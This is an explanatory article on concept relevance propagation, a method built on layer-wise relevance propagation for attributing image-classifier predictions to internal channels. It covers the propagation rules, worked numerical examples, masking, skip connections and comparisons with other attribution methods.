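# Concept relevance propagation: attributing a neural network's predictions to its internal concepts

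## Heatmaps, internal channels and layer-wise relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) explains individual predictions of a trained neural network by measuring how much each internal part of the network contributed to a prediction and showing where in the input that contribution came from. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced CRP, mainly for image classifiers. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. CRP is a small addition to an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and most of its strengths and weaknesses come from LRP.

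### What a heatmap leaves open

Explanations of image classifiers are usually heatmaps, which colour the pixels that contributed to the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues computed one for a photograph that a bird classifier had labelled "Northern Flicker", a North American woodpecker. The heatmap marked the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether the colour or the shape of those parts had mattered, or how much they had mattered compared with the feathers. Heatmaps for other species were no more helpful, because they also nearly always marked the head or upper body. Heatmaps for a classifier that estimates people's ages had the same problem, marking the region around the eyes for a small child, a young adult and a person over 60.

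Other methods start from the network instead of the photograph. In activation maximization, a researcher collects or generates the pictures that make an internal unit respond most strongly. If all of those pictures contain red spots, the unit probably detects red spots. But that doesn't show whether red spots affected how the network classified this particular bird.

Researchers call the two kinds of explanation local and global. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes local methods as explaining individual decisions through the features that mattered in one input, and global methods as characterizing a model's behaviour more generally. CRP is meant to do both at once by showing which patterns the network has learned to detect, which of them it used for a given prediction, and where in the input it found them.

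### Layers, channels and logits

An image network takes a grid of pixel values and computes new numbers from it in a series of steps called layers. Each number a layer produces is the activation of one neuron. To compute it, the network multiplies each incoming activation by a weight and adds up the products. Most image classifiers then replace a negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Training sets the weights, which stay fixed afterwards.

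In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below. A convolutional layer instead applies a small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image and records how strongly each position matches the filter. The resulting grid is called a feature map, or channel. A layer may have hundreds of channels; one might respond to red patches and another to horizontal edges. In a fully connected layer, each neuron counts as its own channel.

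The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, but LRP normally starts from the logit of the class being explained. Nobody can explain such a network by reading its weights. VGG-16, a 2014 classifier that many LRP experiments use, has 138 million of them, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

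### Dividing a score among its causes

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a way to split a classifier's output among the pixels of its input. The network makes its prediction as usual, and LRP keeps all the activations. LRP then works backwards from the logit, dividing each neuron's score, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed it. Relevance is positive if a pixel or neuron supported the chosen output and negative if it counted against it.

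Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_{ij}$ the weight on its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer up. The contribution of $i$ to $j$, and the sum of all contributions to $j$, are

$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}.$$

Once LRP has the relevance $R_j$ of the upper neuron, it sends each input a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

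A neuron usually feeds several neurons above it, so its own relevance is the total of what comes back from them:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

ReLU needs no rule of its own, because relevance passes through it unchanged.

A small network illustrates the procedure. It has two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and two internal neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The weights into $h_1$ are 2 and 1, so the inputs contribute 2 and 2, and its activation is 4. The weights into $h_2$ are 3 and −1, so the inputs contribute 3 and −2, and its activation is 1. The output has weight 2 on $h_1$ and −3 on $h_2$, so the logit is 8 − 3 = 5.

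In the backward pass, the logit of 5 splits into 8 for $h_1$ and −3 for $h_2$. The 8 at $h_1$ divides evenly, 4 to each input. At $h_2$, input $x_1$ contributed three times the net sum, so it receives three times −3, or −9. Input $x_2$ contributed −2 times the net sum, so it receives −2 times −3, or 6. In total, $x_1$ has a relevance of 4 − 9 = −5 and $x_2$ has 4 + 6 = 10.

The two inputs add up to 5, the same as the logit and the same as the two internal neurons. This property is called conservation, and its proof takes one line. Add up the relevance of a whole lower layer, swap the order of the sums, and use the fact that the contributions to $j$ add up to $z_j$:

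$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = \sum_j R_j \, \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{z_j} = \sum_j R_j.$$

The same holds at every layer, so the total relevance at the pixels equals the logit. In real networks this is only approximately true, because most neurons add a constant, the bias, to their sum, and Samek and colleagues assign the bias its proportional share of the relevance. If a bias supplies 1 out of a sum of 4, a quarter of that neuron's relevance never reaches the pixels.

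Bach and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing the logit satisfy conservation, and that some of them are useless. For example, dividing it in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would give about 3.6 to $h_1$ and 1.4 to $h_2$ in the small network. The total is still 5, but $h_2$, which lowered the score, now seems to have raised it. They therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can meet, including the proportional rule. In the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the conservation rule is one of five kinds of assumption that attribution methods build in, and no method does without such assumptions.

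The arithmetic also shows what went wrong with the bird. The relevance of −5 at $x_1$ is the sum of +4 through $h_1$ and −9 through $h_2$, and a heatmap displays only the sum. LRP has to compute the separate internal scores before it reaches the input, but until CRP most researchers discarded them. CRP keeps them and can show the +4 and the −9 separately by masking all but the chosen channels.

### Four rules and what each is for

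The proportional rule breaks down when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. At $h_2$, contributions of 3 and −2 left a sum of only 1, and a relevance of −3 came out as −9 and +6. Had the sum been 0.01, the shares would have run into the hundreds. The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$ (zero counts as positive):

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j.$$

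This keeps the division finite, but it also absorbs some relevance where the evidence is weak or contradictory, so relevance is conserved slightly less well. Researchers choose quite different values. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) used 0.001, while *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used 0.1 to get a smoother result.

The z-plus rule drops negative contributions altogether. With $(\cdot)^+$ meaning that negative values become zero,

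$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{(z_{ij})^+}{\sum_h (z_{hj})^+} R_j.$$

Here $h$ runs over all inputs of $j$. No share can now be larger than the relevance it came from, so the rule is very stable. It is a special case of the alpha-beta rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights each group with a parameter.

The gamma rule is a compromise. It keeps negative contributions but boosts the positive weights by a factor that the user sets:

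$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_h a_h (w_{hj} + \gamma w_{hj}^+)} R_j.$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is the proportional rule. As $\gamma$ grows, it approaches the z-plus rule, provided the incoming activations are not negative.

The flat rule ignores weights and activations and divides relevance equally among the $n_j$ inputs of a neuron:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{n_j} R_j.$$

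It shows which area of the image a neuron uses, without singling out anything inside it. Users can set the resolution of a heatmap by choosing how many of the lowest layers use this rule (*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, 2022).

The table shows how much the choice of rule affects the relevance scores in the small network. The top layer always uses the proportional rule, so $h_1$ has a relevance of 8 and $h_2$ has −3. Only the rule for the lower layer changes. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ are set to 1, which is much larger than usual for $\varepsilon$, to make the effect visible.

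| Rule in the lower layer | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| Epsilon | −1.3 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Gamma | −0.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Z-plus | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Flat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Input $x_1$ counts against the output under three of the rules and in favour of it under the other two, though the network and the prediction are the same throughout. (The epsilon total stays so close to 5 by luck: $h_1$ loses 1.6 of positive relevance and $h_2$ loses 1.5 of negative.)

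Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues published in 2017, gives some theoretical basis for choosing a propagation rule. It treats each neuron's relevance as a simple function of the activations in the layer below and approximates that function linearly around a reference point. Samek and colleagues show that different reference points yield the proportional, epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules, while the flat rule has no such derivation.

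### Why different layers get different rules

Early work applied one rule to the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways this fails.

In a ReLU network without biases, the proportional rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, the rate at which the logit changes when that input changes. In the small network the gradients are −5 and 5, and multiplying them by the inputs 1 and 2 gives −5 and 10 again. In deep networks, gradients can change completely between two nearly identical images, which researchers call gradient shattering. This makes heatmaps from the proportional rule noisy, and the epsilon rule with a small $\varepsilon$ is hardly better.

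Using z-plus in every layer gives clean heatmaps, but they hardly depend on the class. In the small network, z-plus at the top would send the whole logit to $h_1$, and the two inputs would get equal shares. Any other class with a positive weight on $h_1$ and a negative weight on $h_2$ would get the same split. Kohlbrenner and colleagues demonstrate this on a photograph of a dog and a cat. When a single rule is used in every layer, the heatmaps for "Bernese Mountain Dog" and "Tiger Cat" highlight much the same areas.

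The usual remedy is a composite, which applies different rules at different depths. Fully connected layers near the output get the epsilon rule, because the balance of positive and negative evidence in those layers separates one class from another. The convolutional layers, where noise would otherwise build up, get z-plus or another alpha-beta rule. The first layer often gets the flat rule, because z-plus assumes inputs that are never negative, and pixel values can be negative after the usual preprocessing centres them around zero. Achtibat and colleagues use this combination of epsilon, z-plus and flat for their image classifiers. On the photograph of the dog and the cat, a composite does separate the two animals.

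Kohlbrenner and colleagues also tested composites on ImageNet and Pascal VOC, two large image collections in which annotators had drawn boxes around the objects. They measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell inside the box, and found that composites located objects better than LRP with a single rule. This measure makes sense only if the classifier relies on the object and not on the background, so they covered each in turn and found that covering the object lowered the logit more. These results are decent evidence that composites put relevance in the right region, but much weaker evidence about which features inside it mattered, which is what CRP is meant to show.

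The recipe is not the best choice for every network, either. Samek and colleagues report that z-plus alone beat a composite on a network that answers questions about pictures, and that the epsilon rule worked well on a text classifier. They recommend the gamma rule for convolutional layers, whereas Sarpong and Commey place it in the upper layers of deep classifiers. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), the main drawback of the modified rules is the need to adjust parameters and mix rules for each dataset. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) deleted or inserted channels in order of relevance and measured the change in the output. The epsilon rule did better than other LRP rules on this test, even though tests of object location tend to favour z-plus.

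### Merging batch normalization first

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which make training more stable by rescaling each channel to a standard range. After training, such a layer only applies fixed numbers. If $z$ is the sum that arrives from the preceding linear layer (a convolutional or fully connected layer before its ReLU), the output is

$$y = s\,(z - \mu) + c,$$

where $\mu$ is a stored average, $s$ a fixed scale and $c$ a fixed shift. A linear layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$, followed by this step, computes exactly the same thing as a single linear layer with weights $s w$ and bias $s(b - \mu) + c$. Before running LRP, researchers usually replace the pair with that single layer. The predictions stay the same.

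Merging a batch normalization layer into the layer before it does not change the function a network computes, but it can change the relevance scores, because LRP follows the individual steps of the computation. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 2 and −3, which add up to −1, and batch normalization then adds 2 to give an output of 1. If batch normalization is a separate layer, its only input is −1. Because this input is negative, z-plus passes no relevance further down. In the merged layer, the contributions are 2, −3 and a bias of 2, so the input that contributed 2 gets half of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues merge these layers before computing any scores, and cite earlier measurements in which merging significantly improved the explanations.

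### One channel, one concept

LRP gives each channel a relevance equal to the sum of the scores at all positions in its feature map. The statement "channel 10 contributed a great deal" is an explanation only if the reader knows what channel 10 stands for. Achtibat and colleagues use the working assumption that each channel represents exactly one concept, meaning whatever pattern the channel responds to, whether or not people have a word for it.

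The assumption that channels act as concept detectors is based on a decade of earlier studies, which found single neurons or channels that responded to recognizable patterns nobody had trained them to detect. Channels in the early layers responded to edges and textures, and those in later layers to whole objects. One study reported neurons that responded to the same thing whether it appeared as a photograph, a cartoon or its written name. The most systematic evidence came from Network Dissection, a 2017 method that uses images in which people have outlined every object and texture, and measures how well the area where a channel is active matches each outline. Heydari and colleagues still treated feature maps as concept detectors in 2026. The assumption often fails, but it makes the method easy to state, because asking about a concept then means picking a channel.

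## Attributing a prediction through chosen channels

To find out what a chosen channel contributed, CRP runs the usual LRP backward pass, but at that channel's layer it sets the relevance of all other channels to zero before continuing down to the pixels. The resulting heatmap, called a conditional map, contains only the relevance that passed through the chosen channel.

LRP already selects a single output to explain, and CRP makes the same kind of selection in the hidden layers. An image classifier may have 1,000 logits, and LRP sets all but one of them to zero before it starts. Using a classifier of handwritten digits, Achtibat and colleagues show that if all ten outputs are included in the backward pass, the heatmap is the sum of ten class heatmaps, and a negative score no longer counts against any particular digit.

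### The masked rule

The user writes the selection as a condition set, θ, which lists the outputs and internal units through which relevance may flow. The set {output: dog, layer $l$: fur} asks how much a channel for fur in layer $l$ contributed to the logit for "dog". Let $\theta_l$ be the part of the list that concerns layer $l$, and let $\theta$ hold the conditions from the layers above it. The LRP rule then becomes

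$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \cdot \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc} \cdot R_j(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta).$$

The fraction is the same share as in ordinary LRP, and $R_j(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta)$ is the relevance that reached neuron $j$ under the conditions in higher layers. CRP adds the sum in the middle. The Kronecker delta $\delta_{jc}$ equals 1 if $j$ and $c$ are the same unit and 0 otherwise, so the sum is 1 for a unit on the list and 0 for every other unit. In software, this is a multiplication by a mask of ones and zeros. By convention, a layer with no conditions has a mask of all ones, so all relevance passes through it. Any LRP rule can supply the fraction, so CRP also works with composites.

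In a convolutional layer, a neuron has a position $(p, q)$ as well as a channel $j$, and the mask ignores the position:

$$R_{i \leftarrow (p,q,j)} = m_j \, R_{(p,q,j)} \, \frac{z_{i(p,q,j)}}{z_{(p,q,j)}}.$$

Here $m_j$ is the mask, which is 1 if channel $j$ is on the list and 0 otherwise. A chosen channel therefore keeps its relevance at every position. This makes sense because the channel applies the same filter everywhere, and it saves the user from needing to know where in the picture to look. The last convolutional layers of VGG-16 have about 100,000 neurons each but only 512 channels.

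To get one number for a concept, CRP adds up the conditional map. Adding over a region $\mathcal{I}$ instead of the whole image gives the concept's relevance in that region:

$$R(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta) = \sum_i R_i(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta), \qquad R_{\mathcal{I}}(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_i(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta).$$

The regional sums can be used to rank concepts separately for each part of an image. The totals can differ from what the ordinary heatmap suggests. In a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that "fur" had a higher total than "eye", although the area around the eye dominated the ordinary heatmap. The relevance of "eye" was concentrated on few pixels, which made them bright, while the relevance of "fur" was spread thinly over the animal.

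According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Concept Relevance Propagation*, a page by the institute that developed the method, a user first runs an ordinary backward pass to find the relevance of every channel along the way, then runs conditional passes for the channels of interest. In the code example on PyPI's *zennit crp* page, which describes the developers' own software, the condition set `{'features.27': [50], 'y': [1]}` selects channel 50 of the layer `features.27` and output 1. A separate implementation, described in Julia-XAI's *Concept Relevance Propagation*, sets conditions on one hidden layer at a time. It can pick the most relevant channels automatically and returns a heatmap for each.

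### A worked example

Take a network with inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2 = 3, \qquad h_2 = 2x_1 - x_2 = 3, \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2 = 3.$$

Each hidden neuron has a ReLU, which leaves its sum unchanged because both sums are positive. The proportional rule splits the output of 3 into 6 for $h_1$ and −3 for $h_2$.

For the map through $h_1$, CRP sets the −3 at $h_2$ to zero and passes on the 6 at $h_1$. Input $x_1$ contributed 2 of the 3 units at $h_1$ and $x_2$ contributed 1, so they receive 4 and 2. For the map through $h_2$, CRP passes on only the −3. Input $x_1$ contributed 4 to the sum of 3 at $h_2$, so it receives 4/3 of −3, or −4. Input $x_2$ contributed −1, so it receives −1/3 of −3, or 1.

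| Units in the condition set | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $y$ and $h_1$ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| $y$ and $h_2$ | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| $y$ only (the ordinary map) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

On both paths, $x_1$ has the larger absolute score. Its two scores cancel, so an ordinary heatmap would leave it blank, as if the network had not used it.

The zero is correct for small changes in $x_1$, because substituting the hidden neurons into the output gives $y = 3x_2$. But a large change, such as $x_1$ dropping to 0, does affect the output. The sum at $h_2$ becomes −1, ReLU turns it into 0, and the output falls from 3 to 2. The cancellation holds only while both hidden neurons are active, and the ordinary map doesn't show that anything cancels.

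### "Or" within a layer, "and" across layers

Achtibat and colleagues note that several conditions in one layer act like a logical "or", and conditions in different layers like an "and". Relevance follows paths from the logit to a pixel, and in a plain layered network each path goes through exactly one neuron in each layer. If the condition set lists two channels of the same layer, a path counts if it goes through either of them. No path goes through both, so the map for the pair is the sum of the two separate maps.

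If the set lists channels in two different layers, both layers are masked, and only relevance that passed through a listed channel in each one reaches the pixels. Each entry in a conditional map combines conditions in the same way. For example, the 4 in the table is the relevance that passed through $y$, $h_1$ and $x_1$.

Here "and" and "or" describe paths through the network, not the contents of the image. A map for "fur or eye" does not test whether the photograph contains fur or an eye, and if one channel supported the class while the other counted against it, their scores partly cancel. The relevance for an "and" can be zero even when both channels have a lot of relevance, because the higher channel may get its input from other channels. It can also be larger than the relevance of one of its parts. In the worked example, $x_1$ has a relevance of 0, but "$x_1$ and $h_1$" has a relevance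 of 4.

### When the maps add up

In the worked example the two conditional maps add up to the ordinary map. To see why this is true in general, mask layer $l$ with one channel at a time and add the results. Each neuron $j$ belongs to exactly one channel, so its deltas add up to 1:

$$\sum_c R_i(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta \cup \{l : c\}) = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \Big( \sum_c \delta_{jc} \Big) R_j(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta) = R_i(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta).$$

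The lower layers preserve the sum because the shares depend on the activations from the forward pass, not on how much relevance arrives. Sending 6 and −3 down separately and adding the results gives the same result as sending them down together.

This argument does not depend on conservation, so the maps still add up when the network has bias terms or the epsilon rule is used. But both make a conditional map's total differ from the channel's relevance in its own layer, which can mislead.

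Suppose $h_1$ gets a bias of 3, which raises its activation to 6, and its output weight drops from 2 to 1. It still contributes 6 to the output, but the bias supplies half of its activation and so takes half of its relevance. The map through $h_1$ therefore shrinks from (4, 2) to (2, 1). The ordinary map becomes (−2, 2), which is still the sum of the two conditional maps. In the hidden layer, the relevance is 6 for $h_1$ and −3 for $h_2$, but the pixel sums are 3 and −3, which makes the two channels appear to balance. To rank channels, it is safer to add up relevance in the masked layer than at the pixels.

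The epsilon rule loses a fraction $\varepsilon / (|z_j| + \varepsilon)$ of the relevance at each neuron. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in the lower layer of the worked example, both maps lose a quarter of their relevance and become (3, 1.5) and (−3, 0.75). With a typical value such as 0.000001, the loss matters only for neurons whose inputs almost cancel. Because the loss differs between neurons, it can in principle change the order of channels with similar relevance.

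People who train their own network, rather than explain an existing one, can avoid some of this by design. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to a small network that reads 512 letters of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible that stretch is in 12 types of embryonic cell. The network has no max-pooling and does not flatten its last feature map into a fully connected layer, because both disturb conservation. It also has no batch normalization, which distorted the CRP scores in trials. Above the first layer, the analysis uses the proportional rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. Even so, in an accompanying simulation, a stabilizing constant in the software's rule for average pooling reduced all the scores by about 0.05 percent, which did no harm because it affected them equally.

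Skip connections cause a more serious problem. They carry a layer's output past one or more layers and add it back in later, and the widely used ResNet family has one around every block of layers. Suppose the network in the example also adds $x_1$ directly to the output, so that $y = 5$ and the ordinary map is (2, 3). The maps through $h_1$ and $h_2$ still add up to (0, 3). The missing 2 reached $x_1$ without crossing the hidden layer, so no mask there can select it. If the software masks the hidden layer but lets the relevance on the skip connection through, both conditional maps contain the extra 2, and they add up to (4, 3) instead of (2, 3). The user can avoid the problem by masking at a point after the skip connection rejoins the block, because all of the relevance has to cross that point.

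For channels inside a block, the scores also depend on how LRP divides relevance between the block and the skip connection. The project page *lrp for resnet* describes two methods that conserve the total. One gives each route half, and the other divides relevance according to the routes' outputs. In the example, the hidden layer would receive 2.5 of the output's 5 under the first method and 3 under the second.

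### Starting from the class or from the channel

So far every conditional map has started from a class output. CRP can also start from the picked channel itself, using its activations as the initial relevance:

$$R_{(p,q,j)} = z_{(p,q,j)} \, \delta_{jc}.$$

A backward pass that starts at the channel leaves out everything above it. Achtibat and colleagues recommend this version for finding what in an image activates the channel, regardless of class. Starting from a class output instead shows where the network used the channel for that class.

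In the worked example, starting from the activation of $h_2$ gives the map (4, −1), because $x_1$ raised $h_2$ and $x_2$ lowered it. Starting from the output gave (−4, 1). The signs are reversed because $h_2$ lowers $y$. For a single neuron, the map from the output is always the map from the activation multiplied by the neuron's relevance divided by its activation (here −3/3). For a convolutional channel, this factor can differ at each position, so the two maps can look very different. A channel for red spots might respond both to a bird's head and to a flower behind it. If the class score used only the response at the head, the flower would appear in the map that starts from the channel but not in the one that starts from the class.

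Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels of a VGG-16 network that all respond to buttons or keys. On a photograph of a remote control, the four channels were active in partly the same places. When CRP started from the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance, the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For a photograph of a laptop, starting from "laptop computer", the signs were almost the opposite. These are only two pictures, but they show that channels with similar activation maps can have opposite effects on the class score.

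In a more extreme case, a simulation in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, half of the 32 units had no connection to the output. Some of these units detected patterns that predicted the correct answer, so their activations contained information about it, but their relevance for every class was exactly zero. For the DNA network, the paper uses maps that start from the class to identify which sequence patterns drive a unit. It suggests using maps that start from the unit to describe what the unit detects regardless of cell type.

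### Other ways to score a hidden unit

Researchers had several ways to measure the importance of a hidden unit before CRP. In the worked example they give these scores:

| Score | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient of the output | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient times activation | 6 | −3 |
| LRP, proportional rule | 6 | −3 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 3 | 0 |

Activation does not distinguish the two neurons, although one raised the output and the other lowered it. The gradient has the right signs, but it measures how the output would respond to a small change, so it would still be 2 for $h_1$ even if $h_1$ were 0 and had contributed nothing.

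Gradient times activation is the hidden-layer version of gradient times input, which gives the same result as the proportional rule in a ReLU network. Under that rule, CRP just splits gradient times input by path. The scores differ only when a composite brings in other rules, such as z-plus, which removes $h_2$ in the table. Some descriptions of the difference between the methods are therefore too strong. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts relevance propagation, which decomposes the output score into contributions, with gradient times input, which it describes as measuring sensitivity to tiny changes. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* makes a similar distinction and recommends LRP for checking which variables a network relies on. This contrast fits the plain gradient better than gradient times input.

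Gradient times input can also be used to compute relevance. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which examines errors by large language models, uses a modified version to get the relevance of every hidden state in a single backward pass. That pass does not show how relevance flowed from one layer to the next. Tracing this flow requires a separate pass for each hidden state, so the researchers run many of these passes in one batch. Similarly, CRP ranks all the channels of all the layers in a single pass, but each conditional map needs its own backward pass.

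Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method for convolutional networks, multiplies each channel's activation map by the average of the gradient over all positions in that channel. The usual heatmap adds up these products across channels and then drops negative values, but the product for one channel can also serve as that channel's map. This map has the resolution of the layer, which is only 14 by 14 in the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, and must be enlarged to fit the image. Since the whole channel is multiplied by one average and activations after a ReLU are never negative, the map has the same sign everywhere, so it cannot show that a channel supported the class in one place and counted against it in another. A CRP map can show this, and it has pixel-level resolution.

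Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts from a concept that a person has chosen. As Heydari and colleagues describe it, the user collects examples with and without the concept and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in some layer. The classifier gives a direction $v$ in that layer, and TCAV measures how the logit changes as the activations $\mathbf{a}$ move along it:

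$$S = \nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\, y \cdot v.$$

If $v$ points along $h_1$, this is the gradient of 2 from the table, whether or not the input contains anything that activates $h_1$. Achtibat and colleagues object that such a score measures how much the output would change, not how much the concept contributed, and that gradients in very deep networks are too noisy for reliable scores on single images. They add that TCAV needs labelled examples and can find only concepts somebody thought to look for. Unlike TCAV, the basic form of CRP assumes that a concept sits in a single channel, though later versions can also mask along directions.

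### Relevance as a measure over paths

In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) restate LRP and CRP in terms of probability. Two of the group, Montavon and Müller, helped develop LRP. The group objects that CRP is defined as a procedure (how to propagate, what to mask and when to stop), so it is not obvious what quantity it computes or whether scores from different layers are comparable.

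Their basic unit is the walk, a path with one neuron from every layer. The worked example has four walks. Dividing their relevance by the output of 3 gives

| Walk | Relevance | Normalized relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$, $h_1$, $y$ | 4 | 4/3 |
| $x_2$, $h_1$, $y$ | 2 | 2/3 |
| $x_1$, $h_2$, $y$ | −4 | −4/3 |
| $x_2$, $h_2$, $y$ | 1 | 1/3 |

A normalized relevance measure assigns a number to every set of walks. The number for all walks together is 1, the number for no walks is 0, and sets without common walks add up. Those are the rules of probability, except that relevance can be negative. For a single walk, the measure is a product of the shares at each step, where $n^{(l)}$ is the neuron in layer $l$, layer 0 is the input and layer $L$ is the output:

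$$R(n^{(0)}, \dots, n^{(L)}) = R(n^{(L)}) \prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n^{(l-1)} \mid n^{(l)}).$$

In the first walk, $h_1$ receives 2 times the output's relevance and $x_1$ receives 2/3 of that, or 4/3 of the output's relevance. The same formula applies to a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before.

The relevance of any group of neurons now follows by adding up walks. The joint relevance of several neurons is the total for the walks that go through all of them. Leaving a layer unspecified means adding over all its neurons, as with a marginal probability. Conditional relevance is a ratio of the two:

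$$R(a \mid b) = \frac{R(a, b)}{R(b)}.$$

In these terms, an LRP heatmap is the joint relevance $R(n^{(0)}, n^{(L)})$ of each input and the output. The relevance of a hidden unit is $R(n^{(l)}, n^{(L)})$, and relevance maximization finds the dataset examples where this value is largest for a chosen output. A CRP map is $R(n^{(0)}, n^{(l)}, n^{(L)})$, summed over a channel's neurons when the map is for a whole channel.

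So CRP's "conditional" maps are really joint relevances. The difference has practical consequences. The joint map through $h_2$ is (−4/3, 1/3), and its total of −1 shows that $h_2$ lowered the output. Conditional relevance divides that by the relevance of $h_2$ and gives (4/3, −1/3), which always adds up to 1 and no longer shows whether $h_2$ helped or hurt. It is the same pattern as the map that started from the activation of $h_2$, (4, −1), on a different scale. For a single neuron, then, starting from the class gives the joint relevance and starting from the neuron gives the conditional one. (For a whole channel the match is looser, because starting from the channel weights its positions by activation, and conditional relevance weights them by relevance.)

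The comparison with probability can fail when relevance is negative. Xiong and colleagues write that adding a neuron from another layer decreases joint relevance, as adding an event decreases a joint probability. But $x_1$ alone has a relevance of 0, while $x_1$ and $h_1$ together have 4/3. Their multiplication law, which says that $R(h_1 \mid x_1)$ times $R(x_1)$ equals the joint relevance, also fails here. They set conditional relevance to 0 whenever the denominator is 0, so $R(h_1 \mid x_1)$ is 0 and the product is 0 instead of 4/3. If every layer used z-plus, no relevance would be negative and these problems would not arise.

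To make layers comparable, the framework removes the leaks described earlier. It rescales the shares at every neuron so that they add up to 1. It also gives no relevance to biases, and in the earlier example with a bias, this would restore the map (4, 2). For skip connections, it copies the skipped neurons into each layer in between, so that every walk crosses every layer and the maps add up again. These changes affect only how relevance is calculated, not the network's output. But the relevance that a bias would have taken now goes to the inputs, so the fixed part of a neuron's activation looks as if the image had caused it.

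Xiong and colleagues demonstrate the need for rescaling on a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. In their artificial data, only step 80 of 100 determines the class. The normalized scores were highest at step 80, whereas the unnormalized ones exploded in the early steps. However, they deliberately chose a version of the alpha-beta rule that multiplies relevance by 1.5 at each step. Rules that roughly conserve relevance would not produce this explosion.

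The framework is most useful for questions about several layers at once. To find which lower-level concepts make up a higher-level one, Achtibat and colleagues pick a highly relevant channel and then look for the channels in the layer below that received most of its relevance. Xiong and colleagues call this a greedy search and point out that it often misses the strongest combination. For example, suppose channel A has a relevance of 5, which it passes to three lower channels as 2, 2 and 1, while channel B has a relevance of 4 and passes all of it to one lower channel. The greedy search starts with A and finds a pair with a relevance of 2, missing the pair formed by B and its lower channel, which has a relevance of 4.

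They tested whether joint relevance matches what happens when neurons are removed. For two groups of neurons, $A$ and $B$, they measured the output $f$ with neither removed, with each removed separately and with both removed:

$$C = f - f_{\setminus A} - f_{\setminus B} + f_{\setminus A, B}.$$

This isolates the effect that depends on both groups. In the worked example, setting $x_1$ and $h_1$ to zero in this way gives 3 − 2 + 3 + 0 = 4, the same as their joint relevance. For $x_1$ and $h_2$ it gives −3, while their joint relevance is −4, because removing $x_1$ makes the input to $h_2$ negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The table shows the correlation between $C$ and four scores. The small network classified handwritten digits, and the results for VGG-16 are averages over 100 random photographs from ImageNet.

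| Score | Small network, pairs of hidden neurons | Small network, pairs plus an input pixel | VGG-16, pairs of channels | VGG-16, pairs of clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Sum of the separate relevances | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Effect of removing the whole group | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of activations | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

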